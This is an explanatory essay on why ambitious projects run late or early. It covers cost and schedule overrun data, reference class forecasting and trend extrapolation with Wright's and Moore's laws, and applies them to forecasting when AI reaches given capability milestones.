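# Which ambitious technical projects finish early, and what that implies for AI forecasts

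## What it means to finish early, and why it matters for AI forecasts

Large technical projects such as tunnels, power stations and national software systems often cost more and take longer than their builders announce. But some technologies have become cheaper faster than outside experts expected, and solar cells are the usual example. People who try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability cite both records, which seem to support opposite conclusions.

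Those who doubt the near dates for advanced AI argue that ambitious projects run late, that advanced AI is an ambitious project, and that it will therefore come later than its builders say. This might be called the late-project argument. Projects do have a poor record. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Alexander Budzier of Oxford's business school said that about 0.5% of projects met all three of their budget, schedule and promised benefits.

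People who expect AI soon use a fast-technology argument. They say that outsiders have been too cautious in forecasting technologies that improve at a steady, rapid rate, and that AI is such a technology, so it will come sooner than outsiders say.

Both conclusions can be true of the same event. Suppose an AI company promises some ability by 2028, a panel of academics expects it in 2040, and it arrives in 2032. That is four years after the company's date and eight years before the academics' date. The late-project argument applies to the company's forecast, and the fast-technology argument applies to the academics' forecast. They contradict each other only when someone shortens them to "AI will be late" or "AI will be early" without saying which forecast they mean.

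### Early or late against whose date

A *baseline* is the date or budget against which people later judge whether a project was early or late, or under or over budget. AI forecasts involve three baselines. The *builder's schedule* is the finishing date announced by the people doing the work. An *outsider's forecast* comes from people not doing the work, such as surveyed experts or professional forecasters. A *trend forecast* is the date when the target would be reached if a measured rate of improvement continued.

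An invented example shows how the same project can be early by one forecast and late by another. In January 2020 a company promises to sell a battery at half the current price within two years. Surveyed experts expect that price in six years. Battery prices have been falling by 16% a year, which halves them in about four years. The battery goes on sale in January 2025, five years after the promise.

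| Baseline | Predicted date | Months allowed | Actual ÷ predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's schedule | January 2022 | 24 | 2.5 | very late |
| Trend forecast | January 2024 | 48 | 1.25 | somewhat late |
| Outsider's forecast | January 2026 | 72 | 0.83 | early |

The trend forecast comes closest here only because the numbers are made up that way. In real cases too, though, a correction applies only to a particular baseline. Someone who takes a company's date at face value has reason to push it later. Someone who has already done that would be correcting twice by pushing it later again, and someone who started from a cautious expert survey would be correcting in the wrong direction.

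### Ratios, averages and the middle project

The last calculation in the table is an *overrun*, the actual time or cost divided by the planned one. A value of 1.0 means on plan. Many writers use percentages instead, so a "50% overrun" is a ratio of 1.5 and a "400% overrun" is a ratio of 5.

The ratio for time also depends on when the clock starts. If a forecaster in 2026 predicts an event for 2030 and it happens in 2032, the overrun is six years over four, or 1.5. If the clock starts in 2012, the same two-year slip gives 20 years over 18, or only 1.11. To compare a forecast with other projects, we need its start date as well as its finish date.

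Averages can also mislead, because the mean overrun can be large even when the middle project roughly keeps to its budget. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final with estimated costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Just over half of them (5,596) went over budget, so the median ratio of final to estimated cost is just above 1.0. The mean ratio is about 1.5 if the paper's figure for each type is weighted by its number of projects.

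The gap comes from a *fat tail*, a distribution in which extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and that this group overruns by 447% on average. The group alone would add about 80 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects, but that mean is only 73% in the 2026 data. If both sources describe the same projects, as the matching 18% in each suggests they nearly do, the other 82% finished slightly under budget on average.

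So an average overrun of 50% is no reason to multiply every date by 1.5. Forecasters should use the median overrun to estimate the date by which AI has an even chance of reaching some level, and the tail of the distribution to plan for long delays. These figures are for cost overruns, and schedule overruns may not follow the same pattern.

### Why builders' dates come out too early

The best-known cause of missed deadlines is the *planning fallacy*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency. They observed that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they have often missed their own deadlines. Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A planner thinks through the steps of the job and leaves out each thing that could go wrong, such as a strike, a late delivery or bad weather,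 because it looks unlikely. But with ten independent hazards of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding some slack rarely fixes this, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, or about 1.7 times as long, and 70% missed their own date. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who ran the study, also found that people often know their predictions are usually unrealistic and still believe the next one. An AI researcher can therefore sincerely agree that software projects run late and still give dates that assume the current one won't.

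Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take, instead of estimating from the details of the project itself. Later writers call this the *outside view*, and call the planner's step-by-step estimate the *inside view*. The similar finished projects form a *reference class*, whose results can serve as a base rate for the project being forecast.

Kahneman and Tversky did not recommend throwing the inside view away. They proposed pulling one's own estimate toward the class average, and pulling harder the less one can tell good cases from bad:

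corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect foresight). Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher would rank a pair of manuscripts correctly 80% of the time, which they convert to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. They suggested this procedure but had not tested it systematically. Still, the formula makes an argument over AI dates more specific, because the corrected estimate depends partly on how well people have told sound technical promises from unsound ones.

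Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A broad class gives plenty of data about projects that may have little in common with yours, and a narrow one gives a close match with hardly any data. This choice can affect the forecast more than anything else. Bent Flyvbjerg, the economic geographer who has assembled much of this evidence, wrote in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget. In the 2026 data, on which he is lead author, barely half of all projects do. Much of the difference probably comes from the class, since the older figure covers only the very largest projects and almost half of the newer sample is IT.

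Advanced AI may have no reference class, since nobody has built it before. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have almost no relevant history, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. But they suggested that development projects in different fields, which are hard to compare in dollars or years, are much easier to compare in overruns, because overruns reflect how realistically people plan. An AI forecaster can therefore use overruns from bridges and software, provided that AI companies misjudge their work about as badly as other builders do. The whole late-project argument depends on that assumption. Planners who insist that their own project is unlike any other deserve some suspicion, because Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) reports that IT managers who saw their projects as unique did significantly worse than the rest.

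### Dates that someone wanted to be early

Flyvbjerg thinks honest optimism explains only part of the record. He debated this with Kahneman, first in the *Harvard Business Review* and then in person. Kahneman stressed the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg stressed what he calls *strategic misrepresentation*, in which people deliberately quote a low cost or an early date to win approval, and by the time the truth comes out nobody will abandon the work. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why the estimates always came out low. The engineer replied, "If we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built." Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that both happen, and that deliberate distortion grows with the money and politics at stake.

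The Sydney Opera House went far over budget, but how far is disputed. Its published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and it cost 102 million, about 15 times as much. The state premier had publicised a low figure and rushed construction before an election. The architect's son, who had his father's reputation to defend, later said the real budget was eight times the published one. Even by his account, the building cost about twice its budget.

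Incentives can also inflate a baseline. In the 1960s NASA's engineers estimated that the Apollo moon programme would cost $10 billion. They raised the estimate to $13 billion after their superiors called it optimistic, and the administration then gave Congress a figure of $20 billion. Flyvbjerg considers this padding the main reason Apollo came in on budget. The programme cost about twice the engineers' first estimate.

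The same reading applies to AI companies, though this is an inference from their incentives. Naming an early date helps a company raise money, but a company that expects to be held to its promises gains from naming a date it can beat. It helps to ask which kind of date a company has given before correcting its schedule.

### Early on paper

NASA's Roman Space Telescope shows how a reset schedule can produce an early finish. When NASA confirmed the mission in March 2020, it committed to launch no later than October 2026, and officials hoped to launch up to a year sooner, SpaceNews reported. The pandemic slowed the work, and in May 2021 NASA moved the date to May 2027 and raised the cost from $3.9 billion to $4.3 billion, according to NASA Watch's *GAO Report on Roman Space Telescope*. In April 2026 NASA announced a September launch, which SpacePolicyOnline's *Roman Space Telescope Launching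 in September* described as "eight months ahead of schedule and under cost." The telescope launched on 30 August 2026.

Counting from March 2020, the overrun is about 0.9 against the reset date, 0.97 against the original commitment, and 1.15 against the date officials had hoped for. Roman beat its first formal commitment by a month or two despite the pandemic, which is a good result for a flagship telescope. Most of the eight-month lead in the announcement came from the reset.

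NASA sets a project's cost and schedule baselines at a review called key decision point C, after the preliminary design, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), an annual report by the US Congress's auditors. The agency does not treat earlier estimates as commitments. This is reasonable management, but if NASA corrects an optimistic estimate before that review, the correction never shows up as an overrun.

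Measuring from a later estimate can hide a cost overrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) followed 37 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects through two phases. Cost estimates rose by 19.7% on average between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, and final costs then came in 4.5% below the estimate made at the start of construction. The projects therefore appear to come in under budget on average if measured from the start of construction, even though they cost more than was estimated at the decision to build. The managers of two Danish bridge-and-tunnel links asked Flyvbjerg and his co-authors to measure from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes, but *Megaprojects and Risk* kept the decision to build as its baseline.

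The definition of "finished" can also change. The Opera House opened ten years late with a scaled-down version of the original design, so even the ratio of 15 understates the overrun. In 2002 the government set aside another 45 million dollars, partly to bring the building closer to the architect's plans.

### What "finished" means for an AI system

A *milestone* is a defined event or level of capability whose date someone is forecasting. An AI forecast has to say what would count as reaching its milestone, because no official event marks AI's arrival at a new level. For example, "AI that can do a researcher's job" is a milestone only after someone specifies which researcher, which parts of the job, and who decides whether the AI can do them.

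Forecasters often tie milestones to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to test successive AI systems. This gives the milestone a clear date. But, as with the reduced Opera House, a system may reach the target score on tidy test problems well before it can do the untidy work the benchmark was supposed to represent. One forecaster can then call the system early while another calls it late.

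Another common yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. Its horizon at 80% will be shorter, so two horizons are comparable only at the same success rate. The measure suits trend forecasts because it is a number that changes from one system to the next. But a forecaster who wants to predict when AI could do a whole job has to decide separately what horizon that would require.

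To assess an AI forecast, a reader can first record who made it, when they made it and what event would settle it. The next step is to look up how late similar projects usually run, then extend the measured trend, with error bars. The reader can then check whether the work has features that let some projects go fast, such as repetition, better tools or spending that shortens the schedule. After that, they can compare earlier AI forecasts with what happened, and allow for delays from construction, power, safety testing and law. The last step is to combine the results, correcting each baseline only once.

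## Looking up how late projects of a kind usually run

After settling on a baseline, a forecaster can look up finished projects of a similar kind and see how far they missed their own budgets and dates. AI forecasters usually need to predict a date, but researchers have collected far more data on cost than on time.

### Cost overruns by type of project

The largest sample is the 2026 set of 11,011 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided each project's final cost by the estimate at the *final investment decision*, when the owner committed the money. They adjusted both figures for inflation and counted costs until the project went into service. They accepted written records, such as auditors' reports and owners' accounts, and rejected interviews and press articles. Eight of their 23 project types appear below.

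| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

IT projects have a higher mean cost overrun than aerospace projects, but aerospace projects are more than twice as likely to run more than 50% over budget. A few extremely large overruns raise IT's mean. Small samples also need care, since solar's 2% is one project out of 41.

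None of the 23 project types is a research programme, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues list data centres among the types for which they still need data. Someone forecasting AI has to use another type instead, perhaps IT for software or aerospace for building something new.

Cost overruns are also a poor guide to delays. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than expected.

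### Schedule overruns by type of project

The best table of delays comes from the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg owns, compiled it for the transport department, so it is not independent of his other data. Durations run from approval of the full business case to opening day. The figures below are ratios converted from the original percentages, and the means leave out the best and worst 5% of projects.

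| Project type | Projects | Share late | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 8 in 10 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 2.40 |
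| Trains | 20 | 2 in 10 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The 80th percentile is the overrun that four projects in five stayed at or below. It is close to 1.6 for rail, roads and worldwide IT, but their medians differ, so the choice among these classes affects the middle date more than the pessimistic one. The UK's IT projects did much worse, but there are only 36 of them.

The consultants also compared dates set at the full business case with dates set earlier, when less of the design was fixed. The medians were the same and only the tails differed, though the consultants had expected the earlier dates to be worse across the board. For IT, the 80th percentile was 1.58 for dates set at the full business case and 1.70 for earlier dates. The consultants think planners anchor on their first estimate, so the typical project's dates are equally optimistic at both stages, while major changes of scope affect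 only a few projects.

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Laura Hurley reported for the university in 2025 that the average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer, though solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports that delays varied as widely as costs. Nuclear plants took 64% longer than planned on average and geothermal plants 59% longer, while solar stayed close to schedule.

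A delay of "almost two years" is hard to use as a base rate, because it would nearly triple a one-year schedule but add less than 10% to a 20-year one. The size of the cost overrun depends on how it is averaged. All 662 projects together cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, a ratio of 1.67, while the average project's ratio was 1.41. Projects with bigger budgets must therefore have tended to overrun by a larger percentage.

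The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), prepared by Boston Consulting Group, found less delay. Of 139 transport projects in rich countries, 32% ran late, and on average projects took 1.12 times as long as planned. But the consultants called a project late only if it slipped by more than six months, and they measured schedules from the first public announcement, which makes the same slip a smaller share of the schedule. They also dropped 187 of 566 eligible projects because too little information was public.

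### When an average is useless

The earlier warning about fat tails can be made exact with a single number. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a *Pareto distribution* fits the worst cost overruns best. Past some threshold, the share of projects that go beyond *k* times that threshold is

share beyond k × threshold = k^(−α)

The tail parameter α (alpha) describes how quickly extreme results become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The estimated α is 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, which consist of repeated standard units, and 0.97 for the other 19 project types combined. These values imply that, among projects past the threshold where the tail begins, about one in 430 goes beyond ten times the threshold in the first group and about one in nine in the second.

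The mean of a Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1) times the threshold when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. With α at 0.97, for example, projects between one and ten times the threshold add 2.3 thresholds to the mean, those between ten and a hundred times add 2.5, and those between a hundred and a thousand times add 2.7. Each tenfold range adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. With α at 2.63, the first range adds 1.58 thresholds and the second only 0.04.

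The average of such a class depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include a disaster, so the next sample will give a different average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that even when α lies between 1 and 2, the average often settles too slowly to be useful in practice. A single extreme project has little effect on a median or a percentile.

The infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve; real overruns are finite because owners run out of money or cancel. The fit also covers only the largest overruns. If the power law with α = 0.97 applied to every over-budget project in those 19 types, about two-thirds of them would have cost more than 1.5 times their budgets, but the table's counts put the actual share below 40%. The 19 types range from roads, which average 1.15 times budget, to nuclear storage, so 0.97 doesn't describe any single type.

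Schedule overruns seem to have thinner tails than cost overruns. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that about one in six of 1,471 IT projects had an extreme cost overrun. On average, those projects cost three times their budget but took about 1.7 times as long as planned. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports that a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice their planned time, and that their schedule overruns had a thinner tail than their cost overruns.

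There is also a theoretical curve for delays. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, used extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random quantities, to derive the chance that a project's delay is at most *z*:

G(z) = exp(−(z_c / z)^(1/s))

Here z_c sets the typical size of the delay and *s* sets the shape of the tail. For very long delays, the chance of exceeding *z* is roughly (z_c / z)^(1/s), so 1/s corresponds to α, and the average delay is finite only if *s* is below 1. Vazquez offers this as a mathematical foundation for reference class forecasting. If the result holds outside the construction schedules Vazquez analysed, a forecaster could describe the delays in a whole class of projects with two numbers, z_c and *s*.

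### Where the 91.5% figure comes from

In their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner popularized the statistic that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. But only about half of the projects in the 2026 sample went over budget.

The two figures measure different failures. Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that a little under half of projects come in on budget, and about 8.5% come in on budget and on time. The first figure, 91.5%, is the share that miss their budget, their schedule or both. The book drew on a database of more than 16,000 projects, and the 11,011 are those whose costs Flyvbjerg and colleagues could compare like for like. Budzier's recent figures for more than 22,000 projects, which the Project Management Institute published, are almost the same: 50% on budget, and 8% on budget and on time.

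The sources therefore agree about budgets, but they seem to disagree about schedules. If half of projects keep to budget and 8.5% keep to both budget and schedule, only about one on-budget project in six was also on time. In the UK government report, four IT projects in ten went over budget and five in ten ran late. Even if no project both went over budget and ran late, one in ten would have met both targets. If the two failures were unrelated, three in ten would have. Delay usually costs money, so the failures should overlap, which would push the share higher still. IT makes up about half of the 2026 cost sample, so the 8.5% is hard to reconcile with these frequencies.

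The 8.5% may come from a smaller group of projects with records of both cost and time, possibly with a different mix of project types. None of these accounts gives the group's size. The 91.5% counts a project that finished a day late the same as one that finished a decade late, and it includes projects that were on time but over budget, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a particular date will slip. The shares in the schedule table, mostly between 50% and 70%, are better for that.

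*Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a 2003 finding by Flyvbjerg and others that 86% of transport projects went over budget, by 28% on average. Transport projects still go over budget more often than IT projects, with seven in ten rail projects and eight in ten road projects over budget in the UK report. If four in ten of the IT projects in the 2026 sample overran, about six in ten of the other projects did.

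### Disputes over the data

Flyvbjerg's critics question both his figures and his explanation of them. Peter Love of Curtin University in Australia puts more weight on changes in project scope than on the psychology of planners. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes two camps, one that blames scope changes as a project develops and another, led by Flyvbjerg, that blames optimism and deception. The Victorian Government review found that Australian estimates of the average transport cost overrun ranged from 12%, in a study by Love and colleagues, to 52%, in one by the Grattan Institute, a think tank. It attributed such gaps partly to the choice of baseline and the kinds of project included.

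Flyvbjerg replies that the estimate at the decision to build is the accepted standard, "followed by academics, governments, and national audit offices around the world." Measuring from that estimate tests whether the people who approved a project had sound information. Contractors underbid to win work, so measuring from the contract price introduces a different bias. His consultancy's UK report does include scope change as a possible cause of the worst overruns.

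This dispute matters for forecasting AI milestones with fixed definitions. Historical overruns are partly due to owners changing what they were building. A fixed milestone can't slip for that reason, so the delays of past projects may overstate how late it will be.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Paul Chapman, an Oxford colleague of Flyvbjerg's. His *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* (2024) covers every Swedish state road and rail project with complete records and a cost above a set threshold, and uses the same decision-to-build baseline. The median of 201 road projects cost 2.7% more than planned, and the median of 67 rail projects cost 1.8% less. About 42% of the road projects and 54% of the rail projects came in on or under budget.

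Sweden may be unusual, as Chapman acknowledges, because it has little corruption and a capable transport agency. The sample also lacks usable estimates for 26 rail projects. But *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) found a similar result in England, with a median overrun of 2.4% across 138 major road schemes and 42% on or under budget.

The UK report has a very different figure for British roads. Its 202 projects had a median cost overrun of 18%, and nine in ten went over. Country and type of project cannot explain the gap, but the treatment of *contingency*, money set aside for unforeseen problems, probably explains some of it. The consultants removed contingency from the estimates before comparing them with final costs, whereas an approved budget normally includes it. Adding a 15% contingency back to the estimates would reduce an 18% overrun to less than 3%. The adjustment for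 inflation may also contribute. Chapman's Swedish data use price indices for road and rail building, while the consultants used general inflation where they had to adjust. If construction prices rise faster than other prices, adjusting by general inflation makes the overrun look larger.

Chapman objects to averages as well. In a study of 620 Norwegian road projects, the mean overrun was 7.9% and the median was 2.0%, so a researcher who wanted to stress poor performance would choose the mean. The objection is fair for the typical project, but it ignores the risk of large overruns. Even in Sweden, 14% of the road projects and 21% of the rail projects finished between 2012 and 2022 overran by more than 20%.

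Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database. Chapman cites a 2023 paper by McLeod that noted the data did not appear to be openly available. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their sample is not random, but they argue that the bias makes their figures too favourable, because organisations that keep and share good records tend to be better run. Sweden's results fit that argument. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also call for other researchers to repeat their 2026 test on different data. Until someone can inspect the list of projects, the exact percentages deserve less trust than the ranking of project types, which Sovacool and Ryu's energy data broadly support.

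Chapman's figures concern cost, so they do little to challenge the schedule table. The table has had less independent scrutiny than the cost data, which is a reason to treat its medians as approximate.

### Correcting a builder's schedule

*Reference class forecasting* uses such tables to correct estimates. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires transport planners to adjust their estimates by an amount based on similar past projects. The method has done fairly well in tests, many of which the 2020 UK report reviews. In a test on 420 Turkish building projects, researchers built the class from three-quarters of the projects and forecast the costs of the rest. The method gave the most accurate forecasts before design, but regression did better afterwards. In a comparison on 56 construction projects, the narrowest class, made up of projects from the same company, worked best.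 The consultants consider 20 to 30 similar projects enough.

They have a stake in the method, but some evidence from outside construction supports it. The same review describes a study of 399 political forecasters in which people trained in probabilistic reasoning, including the use of base rates, predicted more accurately.

Suppose a company decides on 1 January 2027 to build a new AI system and promises to finish by 1 January 2030, a planned duration of 36 months. To find a date the project has an even chance of meeting, the forecaster multiplies 36 months by the median overrun factor for that class of project. Multiplying by the 80th percentile instead gives a date that four in five such projects would meet. For rail, for example, 36 × 1.20 is 43.2 months, which ends in August 2030.

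| Reference class | Even-chance date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|
| IT, worldwide | January 2030 | September 2031 |
| Buildings | February 2030 | January 2032 |
| Rail | August 2030 | October 2031 |
| IT, UK only | July 2031 | March 2034 |

In three of the four classes, the date by which a project has a 50% chance of being finished falls within eight months of the promised date, and the 80% date falls about two years after it. The fourth class gives much later dates. A forecaster who sees all four results before choosing a class can pick the one that fits an opinion they already hold, so it is better to choose the class first and write down the reason. Statistical models offer a compromise between broad and narrow classes. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) used both the raw distribution of past overruns and a multilevel model, a type of regression that can estimate differences between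 groups while drawing on data from all of them.

If the company announced its date before it had worked out a design, the early-stage figure for IT applies, and the 80% date moves from September 2031 to February 2032. If a journalist or analyst has already added a year to the company's promise, the forecaster should start from the promised date, January 2030.

The forecast should also change as time passes. Suppose the system is still unfinished in January 2030. About half of the projects in the worldwide IT class had finished by their planned dates, so this project now belongs to the slower half. Of every 100 projects, 50 are left, and 30 of those finish by the equivalent of September 2031. The chance of meeting that date has fallen from 80% to 60%.

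All these figures assume that the project finishes, because a reference class contains only completed projects. If one in ten projects of this kind were abandoned (an invented rate), the 80% date would have only a 72% chance of being met. Promises about AI systems that nobody has built before may fail more often than that, and neither overrun table shows how much more often.

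## Extrapolating a performance curve with error bars

Records of past overruns help correct a builder's schedule, but they help less with a technology that dozens of firms improve every year, because nobody has promised a finishing date. For such a technology, forecasters usually use a *performance curve*, the record of its cost or capability over time or over cumulative production. Extending the curve to the target gives a trend forecast. Researchers have measured how wrong such forecasts tend to be, at least for costs.

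### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−rt)

Here r is the *log rate* of improvement, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. At a log rate of 0.10 the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, and at 0.50 it falls by about 39%.

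*Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936 and found that the cost of each unit fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubled:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that w is 0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38), a 23% cut.

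The two laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows at a steady log rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a log rate of g × w, which is a form of Moore's law. For solar modules, g was 0.318 a year and w was 0.38, so the implied rate is 0.121 a year, which matches the observed fall in price.

Researchers have struggled to establish whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts better. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues compared the two on 51 technologies and used the true figures for later production in the Wright's law forecasts, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better.

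Cumulative production is hard to tell apart from the passage of time because it is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Yearly growth in magnesium production, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.63 in log terms, compared with 0.21 for growth in the cumulative total.

Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting a date, because Wright's law also needs a forecast of production. But if production growth slows, progress slows under Wright's law, while under Moore's law it continues at the same rate. This matters for any technology whose progress has depended on rapidly growing spending, as AI's has. Past data cannot show which law to trust in that case, because Lafond and colleagues had few examples in which production growth changed much. They also stress that nobody has established which way the causation runs. Making more of something may make it cheaper, but a lower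 price also leads people to buy more.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law must still decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examined electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. Forecasts differed materially between a model in which all manufacturers learn from one another and models in which learning stays within a region or a type of machine, even with the same percentage cost reduction per doubling of production.

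### A trend that can wander

People often extend a trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of past costs. This treats each departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive this year, the method assumes that the price will soon return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a different model, a *random walk with drift*:

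this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average yearly change + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the *volatility*, written K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. In this model, each shock changes the cost permanently, so a forecast starts from the latest cost and its error grows with every further year.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. This average equals the last log cost in the window minus the first, divided by m, so only the two end points affect the estimate. An unusual year at either end can distort the whole forecast.

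Farmer and Lafond derived the size of error to expect t years ahead:

average of (forecast error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The error is the difference between the actual and forecast log cost. Dividing it by K puts milk and memory chips on the same scale, so one test can combine results from many technologies. The t in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift. A small mistake in the yearly rate causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to t, so the squared error grows with t². The first factor accounts for having to estimate the volatility too. It is 2 with five yearly changes and close to 1 with thirty.

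The terms t and t²/m are equal when t equals m. When a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, a wrong estimate of the trend therefore adds more to the expected error than random future changes do. The next table applies the formula to a ten-year forecast for a technology with a volatility of 0.15, about that of solar modules.

| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error, in multiples of K | Typical error in the cost |
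|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | a factor of 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.1 | a factor of 2.1 |
| 33 | 3.7 | a factor of 1.7 |

### How the formula did on past data

A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method on past data, using only what a forecaster could have known at the time. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The remaining 53 included transistors, hard disks, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals.

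For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they focused on the 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead.

Errors grew with the forecasting horizon at about the rate the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that tend to persist, so a good year often follows another. A version of the model with correlated shocks matched the errors at nearly all horizons. However, it needed more correlation than they found when they measured each technology separately (0.63 against about 0.25, where 0 means none), so the model is probably a simplification that happens to give the right size of error.

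The forecasts showed no significant bias for the first 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, though few records were long enough to test this. The errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond fitted the trend to more past data, going from 4 yearly changes to 16. Using up to 35 gave similar results, though only five technologies had records long enough for the longest window. So forecasters should normally use the whole record, and hesitate to extrapolate only the latest few years because progress looks faster in them.

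They then forecast the future price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Using 33 yearly price changes and allowing for correlated shocks, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Their figures imply a middle forecast of about 15 cents, with a 95% range from 2 cents to a little over a dollar, which is wide for a technology with one of the best-documented trends in the world.

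### Faster technologies are more erratic

Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found a close relation between speed and volatility:

volatility ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × log rate of improvement

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They guessed that investors who want faster progress must accept more risk, or that rapid improvement amplifies ordinary fluctuations.

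| Technology | Log rate per year | Measured volatility | Volatility from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The five fastest technologies in the table are the only ones in the sample with a log rate above 0.12, and they largely determine the slope. They do not lie especially close to the line, since transistors were much steadier than the line predicts and DNA sequencing was more erratic. For a fast technology, the line gives a reasonable first guess at volatility, but the technology's own record should replace that guess once it is long enough.

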